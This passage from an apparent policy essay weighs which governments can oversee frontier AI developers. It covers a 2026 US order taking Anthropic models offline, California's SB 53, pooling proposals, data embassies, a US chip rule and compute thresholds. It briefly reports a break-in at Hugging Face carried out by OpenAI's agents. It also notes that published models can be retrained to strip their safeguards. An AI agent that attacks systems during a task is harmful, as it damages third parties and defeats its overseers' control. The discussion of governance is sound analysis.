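The episode provides more evidence about interdependence sovereignty, but that evidence is mixed. The United States controlled what crossed its border far more completely than it has with chips, which smugglers move in large numbers. But the control was very crude. Because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from Americans, the government could keep foreigners out only by cutting off its own citizens too. Border controls didn't help the allies, because a state can use them to keep a model out but not to obtain one.

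As for international legal sovereignty, recognition let Britain and the EU speak directly to the White House, which Legion could not do, but they had little to offer the administration.

### How far the case supports the home state

Appleton (2026), in *The Off Switch*, reads the order as "jurisdiction by infrastructure", which would mean that control of the machines decided the outcome. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so the case can't fully separate this explanation from the home-state one. But the details favour the home-state explanation, because Lutnick wrote to a company, not to a data centre operator, and nobody interfered with the hardware. A better test would be an American developer that runs its models entirely on foreign machines. If the home-state view is right, the same letter would work there.

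A home government's order would work only on a company that obeys. Anthropic had turned down the informal request but obeyed the formal order within hours. It had strong reasons to obey, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that a quarrel with the administration could have spoiled the sale. A developer that had published its weights could not have complied.

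Such a letter from Lutnick would also have had no effect on a Chinese developer. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) conclude that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. The home-state view is bad news for most governments because it gives the most power to the few countries with frontier developers and offers the others no way to get it.

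Home courts can also overrule a home government, though slowly. In February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. About six months later, in August, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). An order to switch off a model does most of its damage in the first week, so a company with a good legal case may still prefer to negotiate.

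The most serious weakness is that a home state may not want to oversee its developers, or may do so only for its own benefit. Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part, so the scheme is less voluntary than it looks. But when the government threatens companies one at a time, nobody outside it has a standard to rely on.

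The June order was also meant to protect American security from foreign users, and the first institutions to regain access to Mythos were all American. A foreign government worried that Fable could harm its hospitals would have gained eighteen days of safety by accident, with no say in when they ended.

### California as a home state

Anthropic and OpenAI have a second home government, the State of California, which oversees them through published law and open courts. Its main statute is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state summaries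 of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

Every developer covered by the Act must report a critical safety incident to California's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers. Both rules apply wherever the chips are. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which reach $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company valued at close to a trillion dollars.

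California can also use general law that has nothing to do with AI, and a company sued under it can face much more than SB 53's penalties. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI*). A lawsuit comes after the harm and may take years, but the company can see the allegations and answer them before a judge, which Anthropic could not do in its 90 minutes.

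The two home governments don't always agree. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to curb the states' power to regulate AI. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but federal lawyers can challenge one in court, and Congress could override it. Foreign regulators also benefit from SB 53 without having to negotiate, because anyone can read the risk plans it makes developers publish.

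## The case that no single state can hold this authority

Each view so far assumes that a government can oversee a frontier developer if it controls the right thing, whether the data centre, the supply of chips, the market or the headquarters. There are two arguments against that assumption. One is that companies already hold the authority, because they decide who may use a model and on what terms. The other is that every state has only part of what oversight requires, so states must pool what they have.

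### Companies that write the rules

Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* (2025), an essay in *International Organization*, calls the leading AI companies "digital warlords". Like warlords, they do well where public institutions are weak, and governments can contain them or buy their cooperation but never fully control them. Their power comes from controlling technical foundations that everyone else needs, rather than from ruling by force.

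Weymouth's evidence is about market share and the rules that companies write. Nvidia supplies 92 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres, and TSMC accounts for 65 per cent of the world's contract chip manufacturing. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's own programming interface, so Nvidia sets a standard for the whole industry without asking any government. OpenAI's usage and licensing terms apply wherever it has customers. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026) reports that Anthropic similarly chose to give Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries before the June directive.

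AI developers' terms of use are better evidence of authority than their market shares. A company can dominate a market without telling anyone how to behave, but terms of use prohibit certain conduct, and the developer can close the account of a customer who ignores them. A ministry that builds a public service on a developer's model accepts rules that its parliament never debated.

Weymouth describes governments responding with "techno-blocs", alliances that include companies as well as friendly states, and doesn't conclude that states have lost. The United Arab Emirates, for example, agreed to adopt American technology security standards in return for Nvidia chips, and offered finance and cheap energy. But a government that needs a company as a partner may regulate it less strictly. World trade rules offer little help, because governments designed them to discipline one another.

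Fried's 2026 Hudson Institute report, *Who Governs the Machine?*, relies mainly on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon accepted the company's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons in July 2025, when Anthropic became the first frontier developer allowed to run its models on classified American networks. Early in 2026, the Pentagon asked to use the models for any lawful military purpose, without those restrictions. Fried thinks the ethics of the restrictions matter less than who interprets them. A supplier that can suspend its service because of its own reading of "autonomous weapon" has a say in operations that normally belongs to elected leaders and commanders. And if every supplier writes different restrictions, the same operation could comply with one company's policy and violate another's.

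This evidence shows that companies have control, and some contractual authority over their customers, but not that anyone recognises their right to decide which risks the public should bear. Fried quotes Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, which rejects the idea that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded at the Vatican's presentation of the encyclical that developers can't settle the ethical limits of their own systems alone, because competition and money shape what they build.

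### Krasner's shared sovereignty

Krasner proposed a way for states to pool authority, which *The Hole in the Whole* (Krasner 2004) calls shared sovereignty. *Building Democracy After Conflict* describes it as institutions in which external and internal actors share authority. A recognised state uses its right to sign agreements to create a joint body for a particular task, such as running a court, and lets outsiders help run it. The state gives up some Westphalian sovereignty in that field and hopes for better domestic sovereignty in return.

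The Dayton Accords of 1995 created a body much like this in Bosnia, a human rights chamber. The Council of Europe appointed eight of its fourteen members. Krasner mentions it as an example of outside pressure, so Bosnia's consent was not very free. The Solomon Islands government acted more voluntarily when it handed policing to a mission led by Australia and New Zealand in 2003. *External Actors State Building and Service Provision* (Krasner and Risse, 2014) describes that case and one involving a company, the carmaker Daimler, which in 2000 started a large HIV/AIDS programme in South Africa for its workers, their families and nearby communities.

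*Sharing Sovereignty* recommends such arrangements for collapsed and badly governed countries. Although frontier AI states are neither, the idea still suits a host like State A, which has authority over its data centre but no examiners. A and B could set up a joint inspectorate, staffed largely by B's examiners and empowered by A's law to enter the site. A would not have to negotiate each visit, and its own officials could learn the work.

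Shared sovereignty suits a home state like C much less well, because C has as little to gain from a joint body as from any other treaty about its own developer. Krasner also argues that international rules last only if those able to break them expect to be worse off if they do, and only while their interests and capabilities stay much the same. The United States is the country best able to break a joint regime for frontier AI, and its policy changed twice in June 2026 alone.

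The phrase is also used more loosely. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a joint report from Brookings and CEPS, mention that the policy consultant Pablo Chavez applied it to agreements for American companies to build data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In an earlier Emirati deal, the local company G42 kept ownership of the infrastructure while Microsoft ran it and took on compliance duties. This arrangement divides control of the infrastructure between two companies, but does not by itself create a public body that can examine what developers train there.

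### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a regime that asks less of a home state. It borrows from the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. In its strictest form it would work like this:

1. Governments create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum safety standards.
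2. Each government writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises local companies.
3. The organisation checks whether the government is doing this properly and, if so, certifies the country. It doesn't certify companies or models.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
5. They also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.
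6. After a transition period, a country must have these bans in its own law to keep its certificate.

Market access and hardware would thus enforce the same standard. The sixth step is meant to stop countries from leaving the cost of enforcement to others. Suppose a country earns €2 billion a year from AI trade with an uncertified neighbour and €20 billion from AI trade with certified countries. Without this step, it could keep both and let others impose the sanctions, but with it, keeping the €2 billion would put the €20 billion at risk. Trager and colleagues point out that governments would then need to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

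But the calculation depends on which country stays outside. If it is the United States, the two figures might be reversed, and leaving the scheme would be the sensible choice. A group without the United States could still withhold Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chips and Korean memory, but their makers depend on American technology, so Washington could retaliate.

Trager and colleagues try to make the scheme attractive to countries with frontier developers. Domestic regulators would deal with the companies, which would make it easier to keep trade secrets from foreign inspectors. A country without examiners could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, and a small group of states could start before the rest agreed.

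The scheme has gaps, however. It covers only civilian AI, so a government could shelter a project by putting it under military control. Someone would have to decide whether a model trained in A by engineers in C comes from A or C. Border officials would also struggle to enforce the import ban, because a car whose software came from a forbidden model looks like any other car.

In Krasner's terms, the agreement would be a contract for most members but closer to coercion for a country that preferred the old rules and couldn't afford to lose its trade.

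### What the middle powers could share

A Chatham House paper defines middle powers in AI as countries that can't compete with the United States and China but still want to influence how AI develops. It draws on national strategies and interviews with people building sovereign AI in Europe and Southeast Asia to look for realistic options. It concludes that most countries can't achieve complete independence but can have some control and leverage. Countries could therefore pursue different forms of sovereign AI.

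Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence", under which a country tries to set the terms of its dependence instead of ending it. For each layer of the AI supply chain, from minerals to applications, a government would ask four things: whether a disruption there would stop everything else, whether policy could improve matters within three to five years, whether other suppliers exist, and whether it can reduce the risk of relying on foreigners. It would then diversify its suppliers and insist on compatible systems. The report also describes a "third AI stack", which a consortium of countries would build as an alternative to the American and Chinese ones. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose products most countries would go on buying, fund both institutions. The report says that donations did not influence its findings.)

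García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, go furthest towards joint authority. They compared seven economies on eleven layers of production and seven tools of governance, using four grades based on their own reading of the evidence. The EU leads on five of the seven tools but gets one of the two lowest grades on nine of the eleven layers. Taiwan is a leader in chip manufacturing but gets the lowest grade on every tool. García-Herrero and Dutta want such economies to specialise and combine, as European countries did to build Airbus, under rules they agree before they build anything. The members would share enough computing capacity to keep critical services running if a foreign supplier withdrew. This reserve, which the paper compares to a spare wheel, would make dependence reversible without ending it.

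| Proposal | What governments would share | Main pressure on a foreign developer |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Minimum standards, certification and trade bans | Its home country loses trade and chips unless it regulates |
| Chatham House | Varies with the national strategy | Whatever leverage each country can build |
| Tanner and colleagues | Supply partnerships, technical standards and perhaps a third stack | Customers can switch to another supplier |
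| García-Herrero and Dutta | Rules, testing, market power and a reserve of compute | It must meet joint standards to sell to the whole group |

The three middle-power proposals are mostly about keeping access to AI, which is a different problem from supervising a developer. This matches the wider debate. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that draws on a June 2026 workshop, finds that arguments about sovereignty rarely concern shared large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks or engineered pathogens. Even the shutdown of Fable mainly led other countries to worry about American control.

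A reserve of compute could still help a regulator indirectly. State B will find it easier to ban a dangerous model if its hospitals can switch to something else the same day. But the reserves are small so far. India had installed about 34,000 processors for its national programme by mid-2026, which is fewer than the combined total in two of the Amazon clusters that Sastry and colleagues described in 2024.

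### What came of the "trusted partners" scheme

Governments had a chance to pool some authority at the G7 summit that opened in Evian, France, on 15 June 2026, three days after the American order against Anthropic. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three diplomatic sources on a possible scheme to exempt a limited number of partners from the ban. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the scheme as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure.

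European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued at a working lunch with the leaders and technology executives that sharing was in everyone's "mutual interest", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). She said that Europe and America use each other's technology and that their financial systems are connected.

The summit ended without a scheme. The leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). They also agreed on sharing data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models, according to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026). President Macron said he expected progress on access within weeks.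 On 30 June, however, the United States withdrew its controls for everybody, so there was no ban left to exempt anyone from. In mid-July Bitter still described the partner programme only as a reported initiative, and no list of partners or conditions for joining seems to have appeared since.

Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) argues that France achieved as much as could be expected, but far less than the world needed. Even if the scheme had gone ahead, it would have pooled very little authority, because it was an exemption from an American order and Washington could presumably have decided whom to trust and when to stop trusting them. The work on common evaluations is less dramatic but closer to shared oversight, because regulators who accept the same tests can use one another's results.

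### Why would a state with leverage share it?

Evian illustrates the main objection to pooling, that the states with the most to contribute have the least reason to do so. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance expects a third stack to have this problem, and adds that Washington might see one as a threat and offer members separate deals to break it up. A mineral exporter or a big customer may also have leverage it can use only once, since companies will then look for other suppliers and markets.

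The problem would continue inside a coalition. García-Herrero and Dutta admit that a member with enough compute of its own could stop sharing it and still benefit from the group's market power. They suggest binding rules at the start and shared performance measures, but don't claim these would be enough. They also concede that Airbus was an unusually successful joint venture.

Supporters of pooling can reply that powerful states could also gain from it. However firmly the United States controls Anthropic, it can't protect its hospitals from a model that a foreign company has published. An agreement that made China supervise its developers would help with that. The Stanford memo concedes that serious harm across borders could make governments care more about shared safety. This gives the United States a reason to want such an agreement, but not a reason to submit its own developers to foreign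 judgement.

Small groups of states may have better prospects. The EU, Britain and Japan could agree on tests without American permission and bar the sale of any model that hasn't undergone them. If a developer that had refused one regulator complied with several acting together, that would be good evidence for the idea.

### Authority that a government can withdraw

The corresponding objection to the claim about companies is that they make the rules only as long as governments let them. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in June one letter was enough to take its newest models offline. OpenAI accepted a restricted release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Fried herself ends by describing frontier companies as working under the authority or influence of a few governments.

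Yet authority that someone else can withdraw is still authority while it lasts. A parliament can abolish its central bank's independence, but until it does, the bank sets interest rates. Similarly, developers decide every day which requests to refuse and which customers to accept, while governments rarely intervene. Even when Commerce switched off the models in June, it did not write a technical rule for their return, and Anthropic designed the filter that now applies to every user of Fable.

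Most governments also can't withdraw the permission. The US government can overrule Anthropic worldwide, whereas Canada can only keep Anthropic's models out of the country. To the Canadian government, a company's decision looks much the same as an American decision to tolerate it.

The Pentagon dispute suggests a further limit on governments. The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and punish it, and in April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that punishment. But the Pentagon had wanted Claude without the restrictions, and Anthropic gave up new defence contracts rather than agree. The government could stop the company from supplying a model much more easily than it could make the company supply one on the government's terms.

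## Does hosting the hardware give control over what is built with it?

In the earlier example, State A hosted a data centre that a company from State C ran. Many real hosts seem to be in the same position. Aris Richardson of RAND, an American research institute, and seven colleagues tried to count them in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, the study of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States.

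### Who runs the data centres

The team searched 193 countries in mid-2024, using an AI search tool and ordinary web searches, and found projects in 123 of them. They checked the entries by hand and recorded each site's operator, the company that either ran the data centre or sold cloud services from it. The projects, some built and some only planned, total $360 billion. Few owners publish how many chips they have, so the team used investment as a stand-in for compute.

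| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run less than a fifth of the projects, but these include the biggest ones and account for almost half of the investment. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign share of investment at about 53 per cent. They seem to get this by adding the American and Chinese rows, although most of the Chinese investment is by Chinese companies inside China. Without that domestic investment, the foreign share is about 49 per cent. A bigger problem is that more than a third of the investment, shown in the last row, has no identified operator, perhaps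 because planned projects often haven't chosen one. American companies account for about three-quarters of the investment with a known operator.

The team also estimated how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over. They took another firm's estimate that 54 per cent is on American soil and added American operators' 48 per cent share of the rest, which gives 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76 per cent. The 54 per cent is based on a count of very large data centres of all kinds, not AI chips. Using Epoch AI's figure of 72 per cent for AI compute on American soil, the same calculation gives about 85 per cent, which is probably too high because American companies run little of the compute in China.

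The data are also old for this field, because the team stopped collecting them in the third quarter of 2024. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, it was about eleven times as large two years after that quarter. The study included planned projects, but most of the chips a host might want to control today were not yet running when data collection ended.

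### What a host can do when the operator is foreign

A host keeps its territorial powers when the operator is foreign, and there is some evidence that hosts can hinder builders. About 12 per cent of the projects were delayed, cancelled or had trouble finding customers. The usual causes were politics or regulation in the host country, and shortages of money, energy, staff or chips. In the Netherlands, where a quarter of the projects had such setbacks, environmental rules repeatedly delayed planning. But none of the causes that Richardson and colleagues describe concerns what a developer was training.

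The host's position is weaker when two governments give the operator contradictory orders. Suppose Finland tells an American operator to keep a customer's training records in the country, and an American court tells it to hand them over. The operator has to break one law, and will probably choose the one with the smaller penalty. Finland can fine the local branch or close the site, while the United States can act against the executives and the rest of the business. Richardson and colleagues expect governments to settle such conflicts through diplomacy, and advise hosts to consider beforehand how much diplomatic effort they would make.

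The host could strengthen its position by making it a planning condition that local managers hold the records, or that the host's inspectors receive whatever the operator gives its home government. It could also insist on a domestic operator, though this may mean a slower or less capable data centre. Even then, the chips would probably be American designs, as they were in every AI project where the team could identify them. A host that avoids dealing with the operator's home government would still have to deal with the government that controls the supply of chips.

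### Data embassies

Some host countries have offered to give up authority over a data centre. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines a data embassy as a data centre in one country under the legal jurisdiction and control of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed in 2017 to set up the first one, in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's consent to enter, much as they would at an ordinary embassy. Estonia keeps copies of important state records there so that its government could carry on if an attack disabled the servers at home. The site is not used to train models.

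Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025. The law would let private data centres host a foreign entity's data, software and infrastructure under a foreign country's law, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). In one of the three types of hub, a "guest country" alone would run the site, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reports that the country has not enacted the draft. A later survey of Saudi policy, DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), lists many new AI policies and consultations but not the hub law.

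In Krasner's terms, the Luxembourg agreement is a contract. Each side's promise depends on the other's, neither is worse off, and Luxembourg used its right to sign agreements to give up a little of its Westphalian sovereignty. The Saudi draft is harder to classify, because a law that invites guest countries becomes a contract only when one of them signs, and because the reason for the invitation matters. Analysts told Computer Weekly that the law would let Saudi Arabia obtain American chips that export controls kept from it. If a government gives up jurisdiction to regain access it used to have, it is subject to something like the "go it alone" power that Krasner counts as coercion.

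That pressure eased in May 2025, when the United States said it would not enforce its planned worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. That month, Nvidia also announced it would ship 18,000 chips to Saudi Arabia's state investment fund. Saudi Arabia then needed the law less, which may be why the law stalled, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

If State A made its data centre a data embassy of State C, C would have legal power over the building as well as the companies. A would still control the electricity supply but might have to break a treaty to cut it off. Governments can therefore agree to separate hosting from jurisdiction, and a developer that dislikes its host's inspectors would have good reason to ask for such an arrangement.

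### The American chip rule of November 2026

The United States has extended its authority over data centres abroad without needing their hosts' consent. On 19 November 2026, BIS, the American export licensing office, brought into force a rule meant to stop companies from avoiding the limits on chip shipments by renting the chips in a third country (BIS, 2026).

Under the main test, as Morrison Foerster describes it, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips anywhere in the world needs a US licence if they know the chips will be used in a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. The test covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

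"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked sites, because the rule applies to their combined total. A change of customer can also trigger the rule. An operator that buys chips to serve a Norwegian bank and later rents them to a Chinese company may need a licence for the new use. Data centres that already served Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

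BIS had said since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet is not an export. According to a law firm's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the new rule narrows that position by controlling the transfer of the chips based on who will use them. The rule also drops an earlier export classification for model weights, which loosens control of what the hardware produces.

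A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there may divert them. Qualifying companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, though the seller must report the transaction. Four hypothetical data centres, each with a thousand H100s, show how the tests combine.

| Data centre | Customer | Licence needed under these provisions? | Deciding fact |
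|---|---|---|---|
| In Norway, local operator | French company | No | Neither place nor customer is restricted |
| In Norway, local operator | Singapore branch of a Chinese company | Yes | Nationality of the customer's parent |
| In Malaysia, local operator | Malaysian company | Yes | Place |
| In Malaysia, American operator | Malaysian company | No, if the operator qualifies | Nationality of the operator |

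The nationality principle in international law doesn't support the second row, because it covers a state's own nationals, and neither the Norwegian operator nor its customer is American. The legal connection is the American technology in the chips, as under the foreign direct product rule, and the same objection applies, that the link is thin. American officials can enforce the rule without winning that argument, because an operator that ignores the rule may get no more chips.

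The headquarters test is not new. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) allowed case-by-case review of some exports to China, including Nvidia's H200 chip, but kept a presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. On paper, a company in Shanghai could therefore have had a better chance of getting these chips than its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

Hosts have already begun to adjust to Washington's rule. According to headlines in The Business Times, Malaysia planned to put its data centres on alert over companies on American blacklists, and data centres in Asia are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The rule affects who can rent space in data centres on Malaysian soil. On this evidence, the state that supplies the chips has more power over a data centre's customers than the host state does.

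### Do hardware limits slow anyone down?

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast was reported a week after the rule took effect, and the company could have commercial or political reasons to exaggerate. Still, a company that could easily switch to chips in China would have little reason to expect such a delay.

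A rival, Z.AI, had planned to release a model with about three trillion weights in November but missed the date. A source blamed this partly on American developers' better defences against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. The delay is therefore not evidence about chips alone. Z.AI instead released a model with 750 billion weights and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is true, better engineering can partly make up for a shortage of hardware.

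A host that dislikes American conditions can't yet simply buy from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei instead. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve its products substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls restrict the methods it most needs to expand. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home.

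The best evidence on China's own computing capacity comes from satellite photographs. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They identified the cooling units on and around the buildings and worked out how much heat these could remove to estimate how much power the computers could use. The estimate for the four buildings with dense cooling was 286 megawatts in total, and three were already running. Using estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they concluded that the running buildings held about 113,000 chips, equal in performance to 81,000 H100s. The 90 per cent interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000.

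Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has about 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, so chips are the more likely constraint.

But 7 per cent of the world's largest site is still a lot. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, the equivalent of 81,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in about five weeks. At the bottom of the interval, it would take eleven or twelve weeks. Both estimates assume that the whole site could work on one job, which is doubtful because it probably has many customers. Even so, the shortage doesn't stop China from training a powerful model. It leaves Chinese developers with fewer experiments, fewer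 second attempts and less capacity to serve users. This fits a forecast of longer gaps between releases better than a forecast of no releases.

### How well compute measures capability

Legislators set their thresholds by the number of operations used in training. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is to multiply the number of weights by the number of text fragments in training, then by six. For each fragment, a weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and four when the training program works out the correction. Training a model with 500 billion weights on ten trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25, operations.

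That model would be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26. A provider can try to rebut the EU's presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate an equally capable model that used less compute. California's threshold is closer to a fixed cut-off, though it counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training.

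California's threshold of 10^26 training operations turned out in December 2026 to be too high for many of the models it might be expected to cover. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published an article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with the company's pretraining loss curve, which tracks how well successive models predict text before reinforcement learning. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports.

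Anthropic says that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that some used much less compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that relying on the threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵. The disclosure makes the company look good, because it suggests that its engineers do more with less compute. But McCandlish also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, so it is hard to dismiss the proposal as lobbying for lighter rules.

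The disclosure is less informative about the strongest models. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable to have used more. He suggested that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it now. His figures are speculation, but his distinction is sound, because many capable models can fall below a threshold while the most capable remain above it.

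Better algorithms will lower the amount of compute needed over time, though nobody knows how fast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six, seven and a half or eight months. A tenfold reduction takes about 3.3 halvings. If any of these rates held, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in 20 to 27 months, and a legislature would have to cut its threshold tenfold about every two years to keep covering the same capability. But the essay argues that the two estimates for training are misleading and that the third measures the cost of running models, which has fallen mostly because developers distil large models into small ones.

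Efficiency improvements can also help developers with large clusters more than rivals with small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods save little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one method improves efficiency by 1.1 times at 10^20 operations and four times at 10^25.

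A host's control depends partly on how many other places could hold the training run. At the same 40 per cent rate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs about five months for 10^26 operations but two weeks for 10^25. The 760 or so chips at the limit in the American rule would need about a year for 10^25. As the computation needed for a dangerous training run falls, more countries could host one, and each would find it harder to stop the developer by closing a site. The American limit would also become more useful than it looks today, because it is low enough to cover clusters far smaller than those at the frontier.

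### After the weights are published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, controlling the training site no longer gives control over the model. The American rule could delay Moonshot's next model, but it won't recall Kimi K3, which anyone with enough chips can run. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that the spread of Chinese open-weight models abroad worries Washington and has started an argument in Silicon Valley about banning them.

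A host could partly enforce such a ban by ordering the commercial data centres on its territory to stop serving a named model. Most businesses would then lose convenient access to it, but a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service with a few dozen chips of its own would keep running it. Someone can also retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, using far less compute than the original training took. Hardware still limits how many copies people can run at once, which matters more for spam or mass hacking than for a single request for help with a weapon.

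How much delay hardware control can achieve therefore depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. In October Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. If a government stops a closed model for being dangerous, it may have only a few months before anyone can download a similar open one. Limits on Chinese compute could widen the gap, since the leading open models are Chinese, but other developers may publish their weights too.

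### What would settle the question

A direct test would need a disagreement between the host government and the developer's home government. If the host closed a data centre to stop a training run that the home government wanted to continue, we could see how soon the developer finished the run elsewhere. A week's delay would be an inconvenience, but a six-month delay would show that the host had real power over what gets built, especially if the developer changed its plans to get the site back.

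The American rule will provide evidence about supply sooner. After 17 February 2027, researchers could compare Chinese developers that rented a lot of compute abroad with those that mostly used chips in China. Both groups face the same defences against distillation, so a longer delay in the first group would suggest that access to chips was the cause. If neither group slows down, either developers are getting around the rule or hardware matters less than its advocates think.

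Assessing thresholds would require developers to publish the training compute of their strongest models, including unreleased ones, alongside independent test results. A host that wants to know whether its land and electricity give it a say over the models could require the developer to share its safety tests before getting its next grid connection. The developer might comply or build in another country, and either response would give the host better evidence than it has now.

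## Can a regulator examine a model that it does not host?

A government can test a frontier model without hosting it and without the legal power to demand access. Britain, which had skilled examiners, did so in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The European Union, which had a market several times larger and a statute it could not yet enforce, waited until September for access to the Mythos line, Anthropic's most capable.

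### Who could test Mythos, and when

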